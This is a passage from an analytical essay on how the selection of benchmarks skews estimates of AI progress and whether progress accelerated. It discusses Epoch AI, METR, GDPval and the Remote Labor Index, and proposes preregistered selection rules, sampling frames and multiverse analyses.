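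That unintentionally tested how sensitive the estimates are to the choice of evaluations, and the small shifts are mildly reassuring. The smaller set may not be the only cause of the shifts, because adding a new model to a joint fit can also change the older estimates. Going from 25 equally informative evaluations to 11 would also raise the standard error by about half (√(25/11) ≈ 1.5).

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. EconoTimes reported that METR measured this on the AECI and cautioned that the cause was uncertain. The estimate is close to the lower end of Anthropic's own range, but both estimates used the same index, so their similarity is not evidence that other benchmarks would give the same answer.

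Many of the benchmarks in the index are internal, so outsiders can't easily try others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### The argument from correlation

A common reply to worries about selection bias is that benchmark scores are strongly correlated, so replacing some benchmarks with others should have little effect on measured progress.

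Greg Burnham of Epoch AI tested this in 2025 with principal components analysis. The method finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores on which models differ most, then a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences.

Burnham used essentially the same data as Ho and colleagues, who report that two components explained most of the variation in scores. One roughly matches their capability scale. Burnham called the other "Claudiness" because it combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common in Anthropic's Claude models.

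This is good evidence that benchmarks can rank models from different generations consistently, but weaker evidence that they can do so for models released at about the same time. If two models have similar general capability and one has much more "Claudiness", a selection with many programming tests will favour that model, and one with many image tests will favour the other.

Correlation between benchmarks does much less to keep the choice of benchmarks from changing estimates of how fast models improved. Suppose a company releases one model a year. In most subjects its models gain one unit of capability every year, but in mathematics the yearly gain later rises from one unit to two.

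| Model | Capability in mathematics | Capability in other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Year 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Year 4 | 6 | 4 |

Both columns rank the five models identically, and the correlation between them is 0.985. If the two columns have equal variance, the first principal component accounts for about 99% of the variation. Yet the speed of progress doubled in mathematics and did not change in the other subjects.

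The correlation is so high because both columns rise every year. Multiplying every figure in the mathematics column by ten would not change the correlation.

Either kind of test can show whether the Year 4 model is better than the Year 2 model, but the two lead to opposite conclusions about whether progress has sped up.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The same problem affects one of the best-known findings from stitched scales. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast. Ho and colleagues had found a factor of 1.95 with their main data and about 1.7 when they included scores from before 2023. These estimates are similar, but they are based on largely the same benchmarks.

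Epoch AI calculated a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the factor of 1.85 by repeatedly resampling the models and refitting the trend. The interval reflects uncertainty from which models were in the data, but not from which benchmarks were chosen, because every resample used scores from the same pool of benchmarks.

Looking for a bend in the trend can also produce false alarms. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with perfectly steady progress, and it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Their simulated benchmarks all measured the same capability, but real benchmarks also differ in subject, which can cause further errors.

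The acceleration in the real data is unlikely to be only a false alarm, because it also appears with other methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML V2. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well the curves predicted later scores, mainly over the next six months.

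Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. For these three, fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models was roughly two to three times as steep.

In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the trend for reasoning models also started almost five ECI points above the trend for other models. A continuous line with one bend can't jump, so it represents part of that sudden improvement as faster growth. This affects the factor of 1.85, but it can't explain the whole acceleration, because the trend for reasoning models is steeper than the trend for other models.

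WeirdML V2 was the exception. A single straight line fitted its results best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. However, the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real change.

All three measures on which progress sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can check many of the answers in these subjects, which makes the subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for correct answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

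### How much a tilted pool could matter

Would the pool's probable tilt towards mathematics and reasoning be enough to create a false acceleration?

A constant difference between subjects would not make overall progress appear to accelerate. If capability in mathematics had always risen twice as fast as capability in everything else, the fit would give mathematics benchmarks steeper score curves, and the models' overall capability could still rise in a straight line. The pool's tilt toward certain subjects matters only if progress in those subjects sped up relative to the others in 2024. That is quite plausible, because reinforcement learning is well suited to mathematics and programming.

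Suppose easily checked subjects have three-quarters of the weight in the ECI, all subjects were improving equally fast before 2024, and only the easily checked ones sped up afterwards. Progress in those subjects must then have sped up by a factor of 2.13 to produce the overall factor of 1.85 (0.75 × 2.13 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.85). If the easily checked subjects had half the weight instead, the same progress would produce an overall factor of about 1.57.

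| Weight of easily checked subjects | Overall factor |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.13 |
| 75% | 1.85 |
| 50% | 1.57 |
| 25% | 1.28 |
| 0% | 1.00 |

Weighting the two groups equally would remove about a third of the measured acceleration, and giving the subjects where progress sped up a weight of only 25% would remove two-thirds. These figures assume that those subjects start with three-quarters of the weight and that progress did not speed up at all in the other subjects, which is an extreme case. If progress in the other subjects sped up by a factor of 1.5, equal weights would lower the overall factor only from 1.85 to about 1.73.

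A pool of benchmarks might exaggerate the acceleration in AI progress even if its subjects are perfectly balanced. WeirdML V2 belongs with the easily checked subjects because it consists of programming tasks that a computer can score, yet progress on it did not speed up. If that result is not just due to a lack of data, acceleration may depend more on how closely a benchmark resembles the tasks and conditions in recent training than on its subject.

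The evidence is therefore strong that progress sped up on many checkable tasks in mathematics and programming, but much weaker that AI progress in general sped up by nearly as much.

### Progress measured without benchmarks

Pretraining loss can measure progress without any choice of benchmarks. It measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so a lower loss is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses results that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. The models' log-perplexity, a form of this loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

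The bend in this trend comes almost two years after the one in the ECI, but the results don't contradict each other. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Epoch AI observed that the 2024 acceleration coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning, so the loss might not reflect much of that acceleration. Cotra and colleagues also fitted a trend line with only one bend, which could hide a smaller change in 2024.

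Pretraining loss doesn't completely avoid selection bias, because someone has to choose the text it is measured on. OpenAI used material from its own codebase, so this measure leans towards programming too.

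## Ways to choose benchmarks more rigorously

Several of the biases described above come from decisions that people make after seeing the scores. An analyst can avoid many of them by deciding what to measure and how to choose the tests before looking at the later model's results. Removing the other biases requires new test runs, which cost more and are not always possible.

### State what to measure

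"How much better is GPT-5 than GPT-4?" has many correct answers, so the analyst has to specify the model versions, the kinds of task, the weight of each subject, the testing conditions and the unit. For example, the analyst could measure how much the log-odds of a correct answer rose from the March 2023 GPT-4 to the August 2025 GPT-5 on text-only questions, without tools, with equal weight for mathematics, programming, science, law and general knowledge.

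Writing down what will be measured before choosing benchmarks prevents the analyst from switching to a more convenient quantity later. On HumanEval, for instance, switching from successes to failures reverses which improvement looks larger. Committing to a definition also narrows the conclusion, since a result for text-only questions can't support a claim about AI in general. The analyst must still decide how much weight to give law relative to mathematics, which can't be determined statistically.

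### Fix the rule in advance

Epoch AI looked for widely cited tests that the earlier model had struggled with, but two people following that rule could choose different ones. A stricter rule might take the 20 benchmarks with the most citations as of the date halfway between the two models' releases, then keep those on which the earlier model scored between 10% and 40%. Ranking benchmarks by citations works better here than requiring a fixed number, because benchmarks tend to get more citations as the field grows.

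The analyst should publish the rule for choosing benchmarks before seeing the later model's scores. Trying several rules and keeping one creates bias even if all of them are sensible. Suppose five rules give estimates that vary independently around the true gain, with a standard deviation of 5 points. An analyst who reports the largest estimate will overstate the gain by about 6 points on average. Real rules would share many benchmarks, so the error would usually be smaller.

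The rule for choosing benchmarks also needs to be the same for every period. If the cut-off were 40% for GPT-3 and 10% for GPT-4, the two improvements could look different just because the cut-offs differed.

If a fixed rule depends on the earlier model's scores, it still favours subjects in which that model was unusually weak. The analyst could use a different model to judge difficulty. For the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be a reasonable choice because it came out in June 2024, about midway between the two. The rule would keep benchmarks on which Claude scored between 20% and 80%. Claude's own weak spots would then affect the selection, but they are less likely to favour GPT-5 over GPT-4, and using models from several companies would reduce their effect.

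An analyst who follows a fixed rule will sometimes have to report results from a bad benchmark, unless the rule already excluded such tests, for example those with a known error rate above 10%. Analysts can no longer set a rule before the scores are known for GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, because those scores are public. The best alternative is a mechanical rule written by someone who doesn't know the scores. Anthropic's refits of its index at past release dates are a different kind of partial substitute.

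### Draw from a written list

A sampling frame is the explicit list of tasks or benchmarks that an analyst samples from. Without one, people tend to pick the benchmarks that come to mind, which are mostly the famous ones.

An analyst could sample at random from the 59 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but some benchmarks have more than one entry. FrontierMath's parts and versions fill four of the 59 places, so a random draw would be four times as likely to pick FrontierMath as GPQA Diamond. The analyst should merge such entries, group the benchmarks by subject, and draw the same number from each subject.

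Drawing benchmarks at random from a list stops fame from affecting which of them are selected, but not which benchmarks are on the list. Epoch AI looked for widely used benchmarks when it built the index, so fame had already influenced the list. A random draw will also pick benchmarks that few models have been run on, and someone has to pay for the missing runs.

Benchmark makers have the same problem when they choose questions, and few choose them at random. Andrew Bean and 28 other experts examined this in the Oxford Internet Institute's review of 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

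| How the makers chose tasks | Used at least in part | Used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: deliberately picking items from a defined range of tasks | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: keeping items that meet set rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random: drawing by chance from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% | 7.0% |
| Convenience: using data that was easy to get | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |

The last row has two figures because the review is inconsistent. In its results, the 27.0% is in addition to the 12.3% that relied on convenience alone, but in its recommendations, 27.0% is the total. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, so none of the percentages is exact.

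Reusing problems because they are convenient can change what a benchmark measures. AIME, an American school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A benchmark built from them is poor evidence of how well models handle larger numbers, which are harder for them. Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling or stratified sampling, which draws separately from each subgroup, and argue that a small, well-sampled test can be more valid than a large one.

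An analyst who draws benchmarks at random is therefore mostly drawing from collections that other people assembled by judgment.

### Letting an AI system choose

Researchers could let an AI system choose the benchmarks, though this may not remove human preferences from the choice. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two programs that use language models to carry out research projects from idea to finished paper. Each program had to choose 4 of 20 benchmarks for an invented task, in which a hidden rule sorted sequences of coloured shapes into two classes. The benchmarks had five levels of difficulty and random five-letter names, and their order was randomised in every run. In one condition, the programs also saw the best previous score on each benchmark, which was higher for easier benchmarks.

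One program, Agent Laboratory, chose the first four benchmarks on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, and in 79.6% of 927 runs without the previous scores.

The other system, The AI Scientist v2, spread its choices fairly evenly across the difficulty levels when it had no previous scores, with 18.0% from the easiest level. When it was given the scores, that share rose to 47.1%, and the share from the two hardest levels fell from 41.5% to 24.9%.

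Agent Laboratory's habit of picking the first four benchmarks did little harm in the experiment because the list was in random order. On a list sorted by popularity or date, the same habit would select the most famous or the newest tests. The AI Scientist's preference for benchmarks with high previous scores is a good reason to hide scores from whoever picks the benchmarks. In a comparison of models across years, that preference would favour tests that are nearly saturated and make progress look slow. Newer systems may choose differently, but delegating the choice to an AI system clearly isn't enough to make it neutral.

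Biased choices are also hard to detect afterwards. Luo and colleagues had a language model check the programs' work for faults, including badly chosen benchmarks. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Analysts should therefore publish a record of how they chose their benchmarks, including the ones they considered and rejected.

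### Rerun the earlier model on fresh questions

If a benchmark is included because an earlier model scored low on it, that score shouldn't be the baseline for measuring the gain. A simple solution is to split the questions at random, using the earlier model's score on one half to decide whether to include the benchmark and its score on the other half as the baseline. Bad luck on the first half does not carry over to the second, so this removes regression to the mean. But using half the questions makes the score less precise. On a 400-question test with a score near 30%, the standard error rises from 2.3 to 3.2 points.

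New questions are better still, because neither model can have memorised the answers if experts write the questions after both models have been trained. The experts must follow the original method but leave out any filter that rejects questions the earlier model can answer. Good questions are expensive to write, and new ones still don't correct for a lasting weakness in the earlier model or for the later model's practice at that kind of task.

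Rerunning a model years later can introduce a new error if the model has web access. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) found that about 5% of the tasks in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, assume a date that has since passed. One task asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, written as if that period were still to come. An old model tested today could look up what happened, which it couldn't have done at its release.

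### Test old models on new benchmarks and new models on old ones

If evaluators run each model on the benchmarks it hasn't been tested on, they no longer need to compare different models on different tests. Publishing every result also reduces the bias from selective reporting. Even scores near 0% or 100% help to place benchmarks on a common scale, although they are poor measures of improvement on their own.

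Old models can be difficult to test, as METR found with GPT-3. Access can also end before a test is finished. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had completed 16.1% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance work. But testers had evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model.

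In such cases, the analyst can calculate bounds on the score. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 successes. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%, and if it had completed them all, 23.8%. The leaderboard now lists 15.8%. Bounds are less satisfying than a single number, but they don't require assuming that the missing projects resembled the rest.

### Publish the result of every reasonable selection

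Even a careful analyst has to make some arbitrary choices, such as the range of acceptable starting scores. Combining three ranges with two ways of weighting subjects, two units and two substitutes for GPT-3 would give 24 results. Publishing all 24, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis, prevents anyone from presenting the most convenient result as the only answer.

In this invented example, each figure is the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 minus the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, in capability units. A positive figure means the first improvement was larger.

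| Subject | Difference between the improvements |
|---|---|
| Programming | +0.9 |
| Mathematics | +0.7 |
| Common sense | −0.1 |
| Reading | −0.3 |
| General knowledge | −0.7 |

The average across the five subjects is +0.1. The ten ways to choose three of the five give averages from −0.37 to +0.50. Six favour GPT-5 and four favour GPT-4, and all four that favour GPT-4 include general knowledge. Readers can then debate how much general knowledge should count, which is more useful than debating the overall average.

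If GPT-5 shows the greater advance in six out of ten benchmark selections, that doesn't mean there is a 60% probability that it was the greater advance, because the selections overlap and an analyst could change the proportion by adding several similar ones. The full set of results also can't be used to detect a bias that all the benchmarks share. The main drawback of reporting the full set is that readers get a range when they may have wanted a single number.

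### Applying the procedure to GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5

For these models, the quantity could be the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 minus the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, in log-odds, with equal weight for each subject. The tasks would have to be text-only, because GPT-3 can't process images.

The sampling frame could be the cleaned ECI list without the benchmarks that need images. But the list is weaker for the earlier period, because Epoch AI leaves out GPT-3 and relies mostly on developers' own scores for the older benchmarks. To fill this gap, the analyst could add every benchmark from OpenAI's original GPT-3 and GPT-4 papers, including those since abandoned.

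An analyst comparing two models could keep every benchmark on which a third model scored between 20% and 80%, after adjusting for guessing. The third model would come from another company and have a release date about midway between the other two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be the third model for the later period. Few models from other companies in the earlier period have enough published scores, so the analyst might have to relax the rule there and should say so.

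Next come the missing scores. The table shows what the published comparisons had to work with.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Yes | Yes | Approximate |
| HumanEval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPQA Diamond | No | June 2023 version only | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | No | June 2023 version only | Yes |
| Mock AIME 24-25 | No | April 2024 version only | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified | No | Late 2023 version only | Yes |
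| GDPval | No | No, GPT-4o is the earliest | Yes |
| Remote Labor Index | No | No | Yes |

Only MMLU and HumanEval cover GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and both are too easy to measure GPT-5's improvement well. The most useful new runs would test the March 2023 GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and the mock competition, and GPT-5 on a range of older tests. Running GPT-3 on the newest benchmarks would add little, because it would score near zero or near chance.

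These runs require access through OpenAI, which has never released the weights of the three models. OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 from its API in January 2024, but METR could still run GPT-4 for its January 2026 revision. GPT-5 is the most likely to remain available because it is the newest, but the analyst should confirm access to the exact version of each model before committing to a plan.

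Models used to judge difficulty can also become unavailable. Luo and colleagues had to replace Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one of their programs because it was deprecated in August 2025. A rule based on that model may therefore have to use scores already on record. Developers could ease the problem by letting researchers run old models or testing each model on a broad list of benchmarks before withdrawing it. Models that anyone can download don't have this problem and are useful for linking old tests to new ones.

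Even with a full set of scores, an analyst might not be able to tell which improvement was larger. Suppose the difference between the improvements varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 0.6 capability units. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5's improvement was larger by 0.38 units. An analyst would need about 20 benchmarks that can measure both improvements to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If GPT-5's improvement was only 14% larger, as on the ECI, the analyst would need nearly 400. Very few existing benchmarks can measure both improvements.

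The analyst should also write down in advance how to read each possible result.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5's improvement is larger in nearly all selections and units | Good evidence that GPT-5 was the greater advance on this kind of task |
| GPT-4's improvement is larger in nearly all selections and units | Good evidence of a smaller second advance on this kind of task |
| The answer depends on the weight of mathematics and programming | Progress shifted between subjects, and no overall ranking holds without agreed weights |
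| The answer depends on the unit but not on the benchmarks | The benchmarks agree, and the dispute is about how to compare distances on the scale |
| The confidence interval includes both a much smaller and a much larger second improvement | The data can't distinguish a slowdown from an acceleration |

### Sampling work instead of picking tests

Another approach is to draw tasks from the work that people are paid to do. Two benchmarks published in October 2025 did this. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) started from US economic statistics, and *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) started from the categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers.

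| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 44 occupations in 9 sectors | 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, plus some work from elsewhere |
| Tasks | 1,320, or 30 per occupation | 240 projects, from 550 collected |
| Source of most tasks | Professionals wrote them, based on their own work | Freelancers sold projects they had already completed |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
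| Success | Experts judge the model's work as good as a professional's, or better | Evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept the work as at least as good as the freelancer's |
| Best score at publication | 47.6% | 2.5% |

GDPval chose its sectors and occupations by rule. It took every sector that contributed more than 5% of US GDP, then the mostly digital occupations in each that paid the most in total wages. GPT-4o classified the tasks in each occupation, and an occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by their importance, relevance and frequency. Choosing the benchmark's tasks relied on judgment, because professionals decided which ones to write. They compared their tasks with an official list of each occupation's duties to get broad coverage, but the tasks were not a random sample from a record of actual work.

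GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that require confidential personal data, proprietary software, communication between people or extensive unwritten knowledge. It includes 30 tasks for every occupation, however many people work in it, so a score of 50% doesn't mean a model can do half of the digital work in the economy.

For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues cut Upwork's 64 categories to 43 before collecting anything. They dropped physical work, work whose results take time to appear, and work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web viewer, such as back-end programming. They also rejected projects that required contact with the client. Brand and Burnham point out that choosing projects with visible or audible results skewed the benchmark towards multimedia. Models were relatively good at programming and writing, so the skew probably lowered their scores.

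In February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Brand and Burnham. The makers of both benchmarks sampled paid digital work and did not set out to collect tasks that models had failed. The gap shows that scores still depend heavily on which work the makers sample and how they judge success.

Drawing a benchmark's tasks from real work, as GDPval does, doesn't ensure that developers will keep reporting its results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported that GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval tasks, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gave only ratings from GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' version, in which Claude Fable 5 had 1,760 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748. These ratings compare models with one another, so they don't measure how often a model matches or beats professionals. In September,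 OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra left out GDPval altogether.

Claude Fable 5 leads Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* with 15.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. GPT-5 scored 1.67%, or about 4 projects out of 240. GPT-4 could hardly have scored much lower, so the benchmark can't measure how much GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.

Part of the recent rise comes from better testing conditions. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the three newest models worked with stronger software, had up to 24 hours per project and could revise their work after criticism from a second AI agent. Their budgets were $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, up from the original limit of $30. Separating the models' improvement from the setup's would require rerunning GPT-5 under the new conditions.

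Paying people to judge the work is expensive, but a cheaper automated judge would have distorted the trend. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models, which scored 3.3% on average. When it judged newer models, it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while people gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly but greatly exaggerated their progress.

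METR's time-horizon method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, but AI success rates on the index's freelance projects were no lower for those that took people longer. The Center for AI Safety concluded that the method doesn't suit such varied work. Moving from software tasks to a broader sample can therefore make a unit of measurement unusable, as well as change the scores.

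### Neutral lists and new abilities

One objection to these methods is that no list of tasks is neutral. GDPval's task list gives most weight to work that earns high wages in the United States, while Upwork's gives weight to work that people buy online. Neither includes unpaid care or casual conversation, and nobody has a complete list of what an AI system might do.

The objection is right, and it means that nobody can claim to have measured progress in general. But a written frame lets critics identify exactly what they disagree with. A critic who thinks that GDPval neglects small occupations can reweight its tasks and recalculate the result, which isn't possible when someone has picked five benchmarks without explaining why. The choice of frame also matters less if several frames built for different purposes give similar results.

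A harder problem is that a fixed list of candidate benchmarks misses new abilities. A list drawn up in 2020 would have contained few tasks in which a model operates a computer for hours, because no model could do them. An analyst who kept that list would fail to measure much of GPT-5's improvement, but revising it after every release would again make the selection depend on what the newest models could do.

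Statistics offices face a similar problem when they measure consumer prices, because people keep buying things that were not in the original basket of goods. They update the basket on a schedule and price the old and new baskets for the same period so that they can join the two series. AI analysts could likewise revise the list of eligible benchmarks every two years, regardless of which models had been released, and run several models on benchmarks from both the old and new lists. Comparing the results would show how much of a change in the measured pace of progress came from the revision.

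It would also help to keep reporting results on the old frame for as long as scores on it have room to rise. If a new model improves much more on the revised frame than on the old one, some of its progress may have come in work that nobody was testing before. The analyst would first have to check whether the gap arises only because the same improvement in ability raises scores more on the new tasks.
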